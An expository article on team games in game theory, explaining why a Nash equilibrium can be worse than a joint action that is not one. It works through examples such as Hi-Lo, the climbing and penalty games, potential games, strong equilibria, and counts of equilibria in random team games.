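# Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria in team games, and why an equilibrium can be worse than a joint action that is not one

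## Team games, Nash equilibrium and Pareto dominance

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on the choices of more than one party. A team game is the special case in which all the players receive the same payoff at every outcome. Two people carrying a piano downstairs are close to playing one, since both want it to arrive undamaged. No player in a team game can gain at a teammate's expense, and teams often reach the best result available. But a team can also settle on a combination of actions that no player can improve by acting alone, even though another combination would be better for everyone.

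A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions that no player can improve by changing only their own action. The mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if roughly no other combination would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists and philosophers have long studied equilibria that are not Pareto-optimal, and computer scientists have studied them since the 1990s because learning programs can get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

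### Games in normal form

A game in normal form has players numbered 1 to $n$, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$. Each player picks one action without seeing the others' picks. Together, the picks form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and player $i$ receives the payoff $u_i(a)$. The number of joint actions is the product of the players' numbers of actions, so it grows quickly as players are added. With six actions each, three players have 216 joint actions and five players have 7,776.

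A game is a team game when $u_1(a) = \dots = u_n(a)$ for every joint action $a$. The players therefore share one payoff function, $u(a)$.

Team games have several names in the literature. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2011), in *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games*, use "collaborative strategic game" and list "identical payoff game" and "team game" as synonyms. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use "common-reward game". Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, use "cooperative games" or "games of common interest". They also allow the reward to be random, in which case every player's reward has the same distribution.

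With two players a matrix holds the whole game. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and in a team game each cell needs only one number. The smallest interesting example is Hi-Lo, in which bold type marks the equilibria:

| Hi-Lo | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | **2** | 0 |
| Low | 0 | **1** |

Both players get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Claus and Boutilier use a general form of this game, with any two unequal positive payoffs in place of 2 and 1.

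### Nash equilibrium and mixed strategies

A unilateral deviation is a change of action by one player while the others keep theirs. Write $(a_i', a_{-i})$ for the joint action that results when player $i$ switches to $a_i'$ and everyone else stays put. A joint action $a$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(a) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a_i'.$$

A joint action can still be an equilibrium if a player could switch without changing the payoff. In the payoff table of a two-player team game, a cell is an equilibrium when no number in its row or column is higher. In Hi-Lo, the 2 is an equilibrium, and so is the 1, because the only other number in its row and column is 0. Two players who both choose Low are therefore in equilibrium at half the payoff they could have had. This can happen because the test considers only one player's change at a time,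 so the two players might still gain by changing together.

A player who always picks the same action uses a pure strategy, and one who picks actions at random with fixed probabilities uses a mixed strategy. With mixed strategies, the payoff becomes an expected payoff, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, and its only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one third.

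Hi-Lo has a third equilibrium, in which both players mix. Suppose player 2 plays High with probability $p$. Player 1 then expects $2p$ from High and $1-p$ from Low, which are equal when $p = 1/3$. If both players choose High with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing strategy, and each expects 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get if both always chose Low. The players choose the better action less often than the worse one because if either chose High with probability above 1/3, High would be strictly better for the other, who would then have no reason to mix.

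### Pareto dominance

Nash equilibrium compares a joint action with its neighbours, those that one player can reach alone. Pareto dominance compares any joint action with any other. A joint action $a'$ Pareto-dominates $a$ if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one:

$$u_i(a') \ge u_i(a) \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(a') > u_j(a) \text{ for some } j.$$

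A joint action is Pareto-optimal if nothing dominates it.

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not a team game. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's (2006) account, the police hold two suspects in separate interrogation rooms, and each can confess or deny. Albrecht and colleagues print a version with the cooperative action C (deny) and the defecting action D (confess). The payoffs below list player 1's first and can be read as negative jail terms.

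| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| D | 0, −5 | **−3, −3** |

Each prisoner does better by playing D whatever the other does, getting 0 instead of −1 if the other plays C, and −3 instead of −5 if the other plays D. So (D, D) is the only Nash equilibrium, but (C, C) Pareto-dominates it because both prisoners get −1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are all Pareto-optimal, including (D, C) and (C, D), where any change would leave the prisoner who goes free worse off.

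That last point shows that Pareto dominance can leave many pairs of outcomes unranked when players' payoffs differ. In Albrecht and colleagues' version of Chicken, a game about two drivers on a collision course, one equilibrium has payoffs (7, 2) and another has (2, 7). Neither dominates the other. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, but it gives (6, 6), which neither equilibrium dominates.

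In a team game, all players share one payoff function $u$, so any two joint actions can be compared. A joint action $a'$ Pareto-dominates $a$ if no player does worse under $a'$, which here means $u(a') \ge u(a)$, and at least one player does better, which means $u(a') > u(a)$. The second condition implies the first, so $a'$ dominates $a$ exactly when $u(a') > u(a)$. The Pareto-optimal joint actions are therefore those with the highest payoff. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that finding one takes a single pass through the payoff table. However, the size of the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

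### The climbing game and the penalty game

Hi-Lo is so small that its good equilibrium is hard to miss. Claus and Boutilier devised two team games with three actions per player in which the good equilibrium is much harder to reach, and researchers have used them as test cases ever since. The numbers below follow Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a survey of how learning programs fail to coordinate. The first is the climbing game:

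| Climbing game | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b | Player 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a | **11** | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays b | −30 | **7** | 6 |
| Player 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The climbing game has two equilibria in pure strategies, (a, a) with payoff 11 and (b, b) with payoff 7, and only (a, a) is Pareto-optimal. The name makes sense if play starts at (c, c), which is worth 5. Player 1 gains by switching to b, which raises the team's payoff to 6. Player 2 then gains by switching to b as well, which raises it to 7. The climb ends there because neither player can gain by switching alone. An improvement path is a sequence like this, in which one player at a time changes action and gains by it.

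The climbing game also has a mixed equilibrium in which both players choose a with probability 5/16 and c with probability 11/16. Against a partner who plays this way, a and c each yield 55/16, about 3.4, and b yields a loss. This equilibrium therefore has a lower expected payoff than (c, c) or (b, c), neither of which is an equilibrium.

The penalty game has an adjustable number $k$ in two corners:

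| Penalty game | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | **10** | 0 | $k$ |
| b | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| c | $k$ | 0 | **10** |

Claus and Boutilier take $k$ to be zero or negative, hence the name. The pure equilibria are then the marked cells, two with payoff 10 and one with payoff 2. Matignon and colleagues let $k$ take any value. The cell (b, b) is an equilibrium for every $k$, because the rest of its row and column is always zero. The best equilibria are (a, a) and (c, c) when $k$ is below 10, and (a, c) and (c, a) when it is above 10. When $k$ is exactly 10, all four corners are equilibria, and so is any pair of strategies that mix only a and c.

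Having two best equilibria creates a separate problem, because players who know both must still choose the same one. If player 1 aims for (a, a) and player 2 aims for (c, c), the team gets $k$, which may be −100. Matignon and colleagues call such equilibria incompatible, and the penalty game is the usual example.

Positive values of $k$ are less common in print. If $k = 5$, (a, c) gives both players 5 but is not an equilibrium, since either player would gain by matching the other. The joint action (b, b) is an equilibrium but gives them only 2. So even without randomness, an equilibrium can be worse than a joint action that is not one.

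### Two meanings of "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium"

The term ought to be unambiguous, being made of two defined parts, but authors put the parts together in two ways.

Most definitions of a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium require it to be both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal among all joint policies. Matignon and colleagues define a Nash equilibrium as a joint policy from which no player gains by deviating alone, and call a joint policy Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy, whether or not it is an equilibrium, Pareto-dominates it. Their definitions cover games with many states, where the payoffs are long-run discounted rewards; a matrix game is the one-state case. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, still define Pareto optimality this way, as do Albrecht and colleagues.

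Oliehoek and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other *equilibrium* dominates it. They warn that a joint action that is not an equilibrium may still dominate it. *On Defendability of Security Properties* (2014) defines "optimal Nash equilibria" in nearly the same way, as those for which no other equilibrium is better for every player. The reasoning there is that players choosing among equilibria should reject any that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium. The comparison leaves out joint actions that are not equilibria.

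The two definitions give different results for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its only equilibrium, (D, D), is Pareto-optimal in the sense of Oliehoek and colleagues because no other equilibrium dominates it. Under the definition of Matignon and colleagues, the game has no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, because (C, C) dominates (D, D). In team games with finitely many actions, the same equilibria are Pareto-optimal under both definitions, as the next section proves. From here on, a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium means an equilibrium that no joint action dominates.

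In *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (2019), an equilibrium counts as Pareto-optimal only if no combination of pure or mixed strategies dominates it. This test is generally harder to pass than one that considers only pure strategies. Suppose player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right, with payoffs (4, 0) at Top-Left, (0, 4) at Bottom-Left, (1, 1) at Top-Right and (0, 0) at Bottom-Right. Top-Right is an equilibrium, and no single cell dominates it. But if player 2 chooses Left while player 1 tosses a coin, each expects 2, which is more than the 1 they get at Top-Right. In a team game, a mixed combination can dominate an equilibrium only if some single cell does too, because the expected payoff is an average of entries in one shared table and cannot exceed the highest entry.

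A third term, "payoff-dominant", often appears as if it meant the same thing. A payoff-dominant equilibrium is better for everyone than every other equilibrium. Like the definition of Oliehoek and colleagues, this compares equilibria only with each other, but it asks for an outright winner. Both choosing High in Hi-Lo qualifies. The penalty game with $k$ below 10 has no payoff-dominant equilibrium, because two tie at the top, although both are Pareto-optimal. And (D, D) in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies trivially, for want of competition. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, describe payoff-dominant outcomes in common-interest games as those that are best for all players, and where a team game has a single best joint action, that description is exact. (Risk dominance, which concerns how costly an equilibrium is to leave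 by mistake, is a different matter and comes later.)

### Why conflict of interest is not the explanation

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most famous case of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. This happens because each prisoner gains by defecting but harms the other. If one prisoner switches from C to D at (C, C), that prisoner's payoff rises from −1 to 0 and the other's falls from −1 to −5.

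One can check that explanation by taking the conflict out. Let both prisoners care about the sum of their payoffs, so that the game becomes a team game:

| Sum of payoffs | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | **−2** | −5 |
| D | −5 | −6 |

(D, D) is no longer an equilibrium, because either prisoner can raise the common payoff from −6 to −5 by switching to C. The other can then raise it to −2 by also switching. The only equilibrium left is (C, C), which has the highest common payoff in the table. In this game, at least, (D, D) was an equilibrium only because the prisoners' interests conflicted.

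Common payoffs do not rule out bad equilibria. In Hi-Lo and the climbing game, all players receive the same payoff, yet (Low, Low) and (b, b) are equilibria even though another joint action would give everyone more. A conflict of interest therefore cannot explain why a team in the climbing game stays at 7 when it could get 11.

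## Why an equilibrium can be worse than a joint action that is not an equilibrium

A team can stay at a poor equilibrium even without a conflict of interest, because the definition of equilibrium does not limit the payoffs of joint actions that two or more players must change their actions to reach. Any of those joint actions may be better, and some of the better ones may not be equilibria, as in the penalty game with $k = 5$.

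In a team game, a joint action fails to be an equilibrium only when one player could make everybody better off by changing only their own action. Such a joint action can still be better than an equilibrium, which may seem paradoxical because it is natural to think of instability as a defect.

### The best joint action is always an equilibrium

*Proposition 1. In a team game, every joint action with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium.*

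Let $a^*$ be a joint action with $u(a^*) \ge u(a)$ for every joint action $a$. If player $i$ alone switches to another action $a_i'$, the joint action becomes $(a_i', a^*_{-i})$, and the inequality gives $u(a_i', a^*_{-i}) \le u(a^*)$. This holds for every player, so no player can gain by switching alone.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues call the result obvious and trace it to Marschak and Radner's 1972 work on the economic theory of teams (*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, 2022). Because a finite team game always has a highest payoff, this result implies that it always has an equilibrium in pure strategies and that at least one of its equilibria is Pareto-optimal. Neither is true of games in general. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no pure equilibrium, and the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the one outcome that is not Pareto-optimal.

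The proof uses the common payoff only once, to conclude that a gain for player $i$ would also be a gain for the team. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's gain need not be a gain for the team, so (C, C) can have the highest total payoff and still not be an equilibrium.

### Why the converse fails

An equilibrium need not have the highest payoff. Hi-Lo already showed that, but in Hi-Lo the better joint action is an equilibrium too. The smallest two-player game in which an equilibrium is worse than something that is not an equilibrium has two rows and three columns:

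| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **9** | 0 | 7 |
| Bottom | 0 | **5** | 0 |

Suppose the players are at (Bottom, Middle), where the payoff is 5. If either player moves alone, the payoff drops to 0, so (Bottom, Middle) is an equilibrium. (Top, Right) dominates it with a payoff of 7, but is not an equilibrium, because player 2 would move from Right to Left to get 9.

To get from the 5 to the 7, both players have to change, and that is true in general.

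*Proposition 2. In a team game, if a joint action dominates a Nash equilibrium, the two differ in the actions of at least two players.*

Let $a$ be the equilibrium and suppose $u(a') > u(a)$. If $a'$ and $a$ differed only in player $i$'s action, player $i$ could raise the payoff from $u(a)$ to $u(a')$ by switching alone, and $a$ would not be an equilibrium. (With separate payoffs this can fail through a tie. A player may be indifferent between two actions while one of them is much better for somebody else, and then a change by that player alone leads to a dominating outcome.)

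Proposition 2 also explains why the example needs a third column. Suppose (Top, Left) is an equilibrium with payoff $e$ in a team game with two rows and two columns. A single player can move from it to (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left), so neither has a payoff above $e$, and only (Bottom, Right) can dominate it. If it is dominated, then (Bottom, Right) is also an equilibrium, because a player who deviates from (Bottom, Right) alone reaches one of the same two cells and gets at most $e$.

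With three players, two actions each are enough. Imagine three colleagues who each decide whether to move their files to a new system, and suppose the common payoff depends only on how many of them move:

| Number who move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common payoff | **5** | 0 | 7 | **9** |

If nobody has moved, anyone who moves alone lowers the payoff from 5 to 0, so staying put is an equilibrium. There are three joint actions in which two colleagues move. Each gives a payoff of 7, which is better than 5, but none is an equilibrium, because the third colleague could raise the payoff to 9 by moving too. The argument for two players fails here because a joint action two changes away from the equilibrium has a neighbour three changes away, and the equilibrium condition does not restrict the payoff at that neighbour.

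As the number of players grows, the number of joint actions grows much faster than the number a single player can reach by deviating. With $n$ players who have $m$ actions each, there are $m^n - 1$ alternatives to any joint action, and $n(m-1)$ of them differ in only one player's action. Ten players with two actions each therefore have 1,023 alternatives. At an equilibrium, the 10 that a single player can reach must be no better, but the other 1,013 can all be better. For example, suppose each player either stays or moves, and let the payoff be 1 if nobody moves, 0 if one player moves, and the number of movers if two or more do. Nobody moving is then an equilibrium, but it is worse than all 1,013 joint actions with two or more movers. Of these, only the one in which all ten players move is an equilibrium, because in the other 1,012 any player who stays could raise the payoff by moving.

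Some bad equilibria, but not all, exist only because the definition requires that a player do "no better" by moving alone, which allows for indifference. If two players get 1 when both cooperate and 0 otherwise, then it is an equilibrium for neither to cooperate, because neither can change the payoff alone. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) uses a game of this type to illustrate Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, which must remain a sensible choice when every player has a tiny chance of choosing any action by mistake. The bad equilibrium fails this test, because cooperating is strictly better if the partner might cooperate by accident. But the equilibrium with payoff 5 in the two-by-three game passes it. Each player loses 5 by moving alone, and a sufficiently small chance of a mistake by the other cannot make up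 for that.

### Improvement paths lead from a better joint action to a better equilibrium

In both examples, the joint action that pays 7 is unstable because 9 is one step away. This is no accident of the numbers.

*Proposition 3. In a finite team game, let $a$ be a Nash equilibrium and let $a'$ dominate it. Start at $a'$ and let players make improving changes, one player at a time, for as long as anyone can. The changes stop after finitely many steps, at a Nash equilibrium that also dominates $a$.*

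Each of these changes raises the common payoff, so the team never returns to a joint action it has left. Since there are finitely many joint actions, the changes must stop. They stop only at a joint action $a''$ where no single player can improve, which is an equilibrium by definition. Since no change lowered the payoff, $u(a'') \ge u(a') > u(a)$.

The argument comes from the theory of potential games, which Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, credits to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley's work of the same year. A potential game has a single function of the joint action, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone deviates. In a team game, the common payoff is a potential.

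The two meanings of "Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium" therefore agree in finite team games. If no other *equilibrium* dominates an equilibrium, then no joint action does, because any dominating joint action would lead to a dominating equilibrium. Proposition 1 is enough to show this, since the best joint action is an equilibrium and dominates every joint action with a lower payoff. Proposition 3 also shows that the players can reach a better equilibrium from the dominating joint action without any agreement, each acting alone and gaining at every step.

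Players who take turns switching to their best replies may not reach the best equilibrium, as in the climb from (c, c) to (b, b) in the climbing game. Where they end up can also depend on who moves first. From (a, c) in the same game, which pays 0, player 2 can switch to a and raise the payoff to 11. But if player 1 moves first and switches to b, the payoff becomes 6, player 2's best reply is b, and they stop at (b, b), which pays 7.

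Reaching the better equilibrium can also take many steps. From a joint action that is not an equilibrium, some player can always raise the common payoff by changing their own action, but it may take a very long series of such changes to reach an equilibrium. A well-known problem about networks is an example. Each point in a network is a player who chooses one of two sides, and the links between points have different weights. The common payoff is the total weight of the links that run between the sides, so a division of the points is an equilibrium when no single point can raise that total by switching sides. For some networks and some starting divisions, every sequence of improving switches that leads to an equilibrium is exponentially long in the size of the network. Anagnostides and colleagues restate this result for team games and credit it to a 1991 paper by Schäffer and Yannakakis and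 a 2003 paper by Yannakakis.

Adding two players to such a game can create a poor equilibrium, with the long path starting from a joint action that dominates it. Each new player chooses In or Out. If both choose In, the payoff is the weight of the links between the sides, as before. If both choose Out, it is −1, and if they differ, it is −2. Any joint action in which both choose Out is then an equilibrium, and every joint action in which both choose In dominates it. Once both are In, neither would switch to Out, so the other players face the original network game and its exponentially long paths. The payoff rises at every step, so a team that stops partway is still better off than at the poor equilibrium.

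### Mixed strategies

With mixed strategies, even Hi-Lo has an equilibrium that is worse than a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium. If both players choose High with probability 0.9, their expected payoff is $2 \times 0.81 + 1 \times 0.01 = 1.63$, which is more than the 1 they get at (Low, Low). This pair is not an equilibrium, since each player would do better to choose High every time. The result about two-by-two games therefore holds only for pure actions.

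Proposition 3 needs a small repair here, because improving changes can now go on forever. Player 1 could raise the probability of High from 0.9 to 0.99, then to 0.999, and so on, gaining a little each time without ever stopping. The repair is to let each player in turn replace a mixture with a single best action. Write $U(x)$ for the expected payoff when the players use the mixed strategies $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Then

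$$U(x) = \sum_{a_i} x_i(a_i)\, U(a_i, x_{-i}) \le \max_{a_i} U(a_i, x_{-i}),$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Once every player has done this, the team is at a pure joint action that pays at least as much as the mixture did, and Proposition 3 applies from there. In Hi-Lo, player 1's switch to High raises the expected payoff from 1.63 to 1.8, and player 2's raises it to 2.

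The dominated equilibrium can also be mixed, since the proof uses nothing about it except its payoff. So if any combination of strategies, pure or mixed, dominates an equilibrium of a finite team game, then a pure equilibrium dominates it too. A mixed equilibrium is Pareto-optimal only if every joint action it might produce gives the highest payoff, because its own payoff is an average over those joint actions. The penalty game with $k = 10$ meets this condition when the players mix a and c, but Hi-Lo's mixed equilibrium does not, because it sometimes produces a mismatch.

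One reason a team might play a mixture is that its members may have to follow the same rule. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team gets 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they serve the same group. If both taxis must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, for an expected payoff of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because against a taxi that tosses a coin, driving home and driving to work are both worth 1.5. It is worse than sending one taxi home and the other to work, which is worth 2.

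Their main theorem is that the best strategy for interchangeable players who must all use the same one is always a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of a strategy that is only locally best, meaning that no small change made by all of them together improves it. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action $z$. If every player instead shifts a small probability $\delta$ towards $z$, the chance that this changes one player's action is roughly proportional to $\delta$, and the chance that it changes two or more is proportional to $\delta^2$, which is far smaller when $\delta$ is small. A change to one player's action is a gain on average, so the small joint shift would also be a gain, and the strategy was not locally best.

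This extends Proposition 1 from the best joint action to the best one that satisfies a symmetry constraint. It is also a source of dominated equilibria. If a programmer has optimised one strategy shared by all the players, changing a single player's strategy will not improve the team's payoff. By Proposition 2, at least two players must change to improve it.

### Where the argument breaks down

Proposition 3 fails when players' payoffs differ, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows which part of it fails. The game has a potential with value 0 at (C, C), 1 at (C, D) and (D, C), and 3 at (D, D). Moving from C to D raises a prisoner's payoff by 1 if the other plays C and by 2 if the other plays D, and the potential rises by the same amounts. Improvement paths therefore stop, as in a team game, and here they take at most two steps. But a path that starts at (C, C) ends at the equilibrium (D, D), which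 is worse for both players. A potential guarantees that improvement paths end, but it guarantees that the players are better off at the end than at the start only when the potential is every player's payoff.

Many games have no potential either, and in these games players may keep switching to better actions forever. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, the loser of each round can always switch to the winning action. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies two players who take turns choosing their best reply in games with random payoffs. When the two players' payoffs are independent of each other, the longest cycle in a game with $n$ actions per player typically has length of order $\sqrt{n}$. When the payoffs are common, the only cycles are equilibria, pairs of actions that are best replies to each other.

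A team game can break the proposition as well, if it has no highest payoff. Let two players each choose a whole number, $j$ and $k$, starting from 0, with the common payoff

$$u(j,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j = k = 0, \\ -1 & \text{if exactly one of them is } 0, \\ 1 - \dfrac{1}{j+k} & \text{if both are positive.} \end{cases}$$

At (0, 0) the payoff is 0, and a player who deviates alone lowers it to −1, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. No other joint action is an equilibrium. If both numbers are positive, either player can raise the payoff by choosing a larger number. If exactly one is 0, the player who chose it can raise the payoff by choosing any positive number. Mixed strategies add no further equilibria. If one player sometimes chooses a positive number, any positive choice $j$ by the other is worse than $j + 1$, so the other's only possible best reply is 0. But if the other always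 chooses 0, the first player should always choose 0 too.

The only equilibrium therefore has a payoff of 0, while every joint action with two positive numbers has a payoff of at least 1/2. An improvement path from (1, 1) has payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it. Oliehoek and colleagues' definition makes (0, 0) a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium because it is the only equilibrium, but under the definition this report uses, the game has no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.

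The example depends on the numbers having no upper limit. If 100 is the largest allowed, (100, 100) is an equilibrium with payoff 0.995, and the two meanings agree. They agree whenever a highest payoff exists, even in a game with infinitely many actions, because the proof of Proposition 1 does not assume finitely many actions.

A weaker version of Proposition 3 holds when payoffs have an upper bound but no highest value. Suppose players change their actions only when they gain more than some small amount $\varepsilon$. Each change then raises the payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, so the bound limits the number of changes. The path stops at an approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ alone. This approximate equilibrium still dominates the original equilibrium. In the whole-number game, any two positive numbers that add up to 100 form an approximate equilibrium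 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, since their payoff is 0.99 and no payoff reaches 1. Voorneveld's paper is about when potential games with infinitely many strategies have exact or approximate equilibria of this sort.

### Equilibria that withstand groups

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, so Aumann (1959), in *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games*, introduced the strong equilibrium, which withstands deviations by every group. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) describes it as one where no coalition can change its strategies so that all its members gain while everyone else plays as before. Aumann wanted to formalize the steady state of a game that the same players repeat indefinitely, because he thought players would drift away from anything a group could improve on.

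Between Nash's condition and Aumann's lies a whole scale. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, call a joint action $a$ in a team game a $k$-strong Nash equilibrium if

$$u(a) \ge u(a'_G, a_{-G}) \quad \text{for every group } G \text{ of at most } k \text{ players and every choice } a'_G \text{ of actions for it.}$$

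With $k = 1$ this is a Nash equilibrium. With three players, we can picture the joint actions as the cells of a cube. A Nash equilibrium has the highest payoff on the three lines through its cell parallel to the edges, a 2-strong equilibrium has the highest payoff on the three slices through its cell parallel to the faces, and a 3-strong equilibrium has the highest payoff in the cube.

*Proposition 4. In a team game with $n$ players, the $n$-strong equilibria are the joint actions with the highest payoff.*

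A group of all $n$ players can reach any joint action, so it would switch to a better one if one existed. Conversely, no group of any size can improve on the highest payoff, so the best joint action in a finite team game is a $k$-strong equilibrium for every $k$.

Other games have no such guarantee. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least one prisoner would gain by switching alone from any outcome except (D, D), and both would gain by switching together from (D, D), so there is no strong equilibrium. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) notes that many games lack one, and that critics find the concept too demanding because it allows players unlimited private communication.

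For ten players with two actions each, the number of alternatives that a $k$-strong equilibrium must withstand grows with $k$ as follows.

| Largest group $k$ | Alternatives the group condition covers | Alternatives that may be better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,013 |
| 2 | 55 | 968 |
| 3 | 175 | 848 |
| 5 | 637 | 386 |
| 9 | 1,022 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0 |

The general formula for the middle column is $\sum_{s=1}^{k} \binom{n}{s}(m-1)^s$, which counts the ways to pick a group of up to $k$ players and give each a new action. The earlier paper *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound of the same form and extends the argument about improvement paths to groups. If groups of up to $k$ players keep making changes that raise the payoff, play stops at a $k$-strong equilibrium after finitely many changes.

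However, an equilibrium can be worse than another joint action even when no group smaller than the full team can gain by deviating. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. The team gets 1 if all choose a, slightly more than 1 if one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. As long as even one robot keeps choosing a, any change by the others brings the payoff to 0, so all choosing a is a 9-strong equilibrium. This would still be true if the better joint action gave the team 100.

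When $k$ is the size of the whole team, strong equilibrium solves the problem trivially in a team game, because requiring that the whole team cannot jointly do better amounts to requiring the best joint action. Intermediate values of $k$ are less trivial, since two teammates can often talk when the whole team cannot. Each increase in $k$ can only remove equilibria.

### Games with many steps

So far each player has acted once, but in many problems players act repeatedly, the situation changes, and each player sees only part of it. A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do after everything that player has observed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that when players in such games share a common reward, any combination of policies with the highest expected reward is a Nash equilibrium, but the reward at an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far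 below the highest. The first part has the same proof as Proposition 1, with policies in place of actions. For the second, he uses a one-step game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. The reward is 0 if both choose 0, $K$ if both choose 1, and $-P$ if they choose differently. When $P$ is positive, (0, 0) is an equilibrium however large $K$ is.

When the players have finitely many observations and a fixed number of steps, they have finitely many deterministic policies. One can then write the game as a single table with a row or column for each policy, and Propositions 2 and 3 apply without change. A unilateral deviation is now a change to one player's policy, possibly at many steps.

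In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, and each must pick a door. They score 10 if both pick the right door and −10 if both pick the wrong one, while picking different doors incurs a penalty. With a penalty of −2, the best policy is for both to follow their signals, which gives 5.36 on average. With a penalty of −20, following the signals gives −0.4 on average, so it is better for both to ignore them and always enter the same door, which gives 0.

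A penalty of −10, whose effect is halfway between those of the other two, produces a dominated equilibrium. If both rescuers follow their signals, they average 2.8, and if they always enter the same agreed door, they average 0. But if both always go left and one switches to following the signal, they split up half the time and the average falls to −2. Neither rescuer can gain by using the signals alone, so always going left is an equilibrium.

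## How many equilibria a team game has and how poor they can be

The dominated equilibria described so far all come from games designed to contain them. To find out how common they are in other games, researchers fill in payoff tables at random and count the equilibria.

### Counting equilibria in random team games

Suppose player 1 has $r$ actions and player 2 has $c$, and a computer draws each of the $rc$ common payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, so that no two are equal. A cell is an equilibrium when its payoff is the highest in its row and column. The row and column together contain $r+c-1$ cells, and each of them is equally likely to hold the highest payoff. The cell is therefore an equilibrium with probability $1/(r+c-1)$, and the expected number of pure equilibria is

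$$\frac{rc}{r+c-1}.$$

Roberts, in *Pure Nash Equilibria of Coordination Matrix Games*, credits this formula to a 1999 paper by William Stanford. A three-by-three game has 1.8 pure equilibria on average, and a hundred-by-hundred game has about 50. The choice of distribution does not affect these averages, because which cells are equilibria depends only on the ranking of the payoffs.

The same argument works for $n$ players with $m$ actions each. A joint action has $n(m-1)$ neighbours that one player can reach alone, so it beats them all with probability $1/(n(m-1)+1)$, and the expected number of pure equilibria is

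$$\frac{m^n}{n(m-1)+1}.$$

With two actions per player, the numbers grow like this:

| Players | Joint actions | Chance that a given one is an equilibrium | Expected equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/6 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/11 | 93 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1/21 | 49,932 |

Each extra player with two actions adds a neighbour whose payoff a joint action must beat to be an equilibrium, but also doubles the number of joint actions. The same mathematics appears in the study of evolution, as Pahujani and Krug (2025) explain in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*. A genotype is a sequence of sites that each hold one of several variants, a mutation changes one site, and a peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours. If sites are players and fitness is payoff, the peaks are the pure equilibria. Ronald Fisher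 thought that peaks would be rare when there are many sites, while Sewall Wright thought that there would be a great many. When fitness is random, both were right, because adding sites lowers the fraction of genotypes that are peaks but raises their number. Pahujani and Krug also give the variance, which for ten players with two actions means a standard deviation of about 6 around the average of 93. Nearly all such games therefore have dozens of dominated equilibria.

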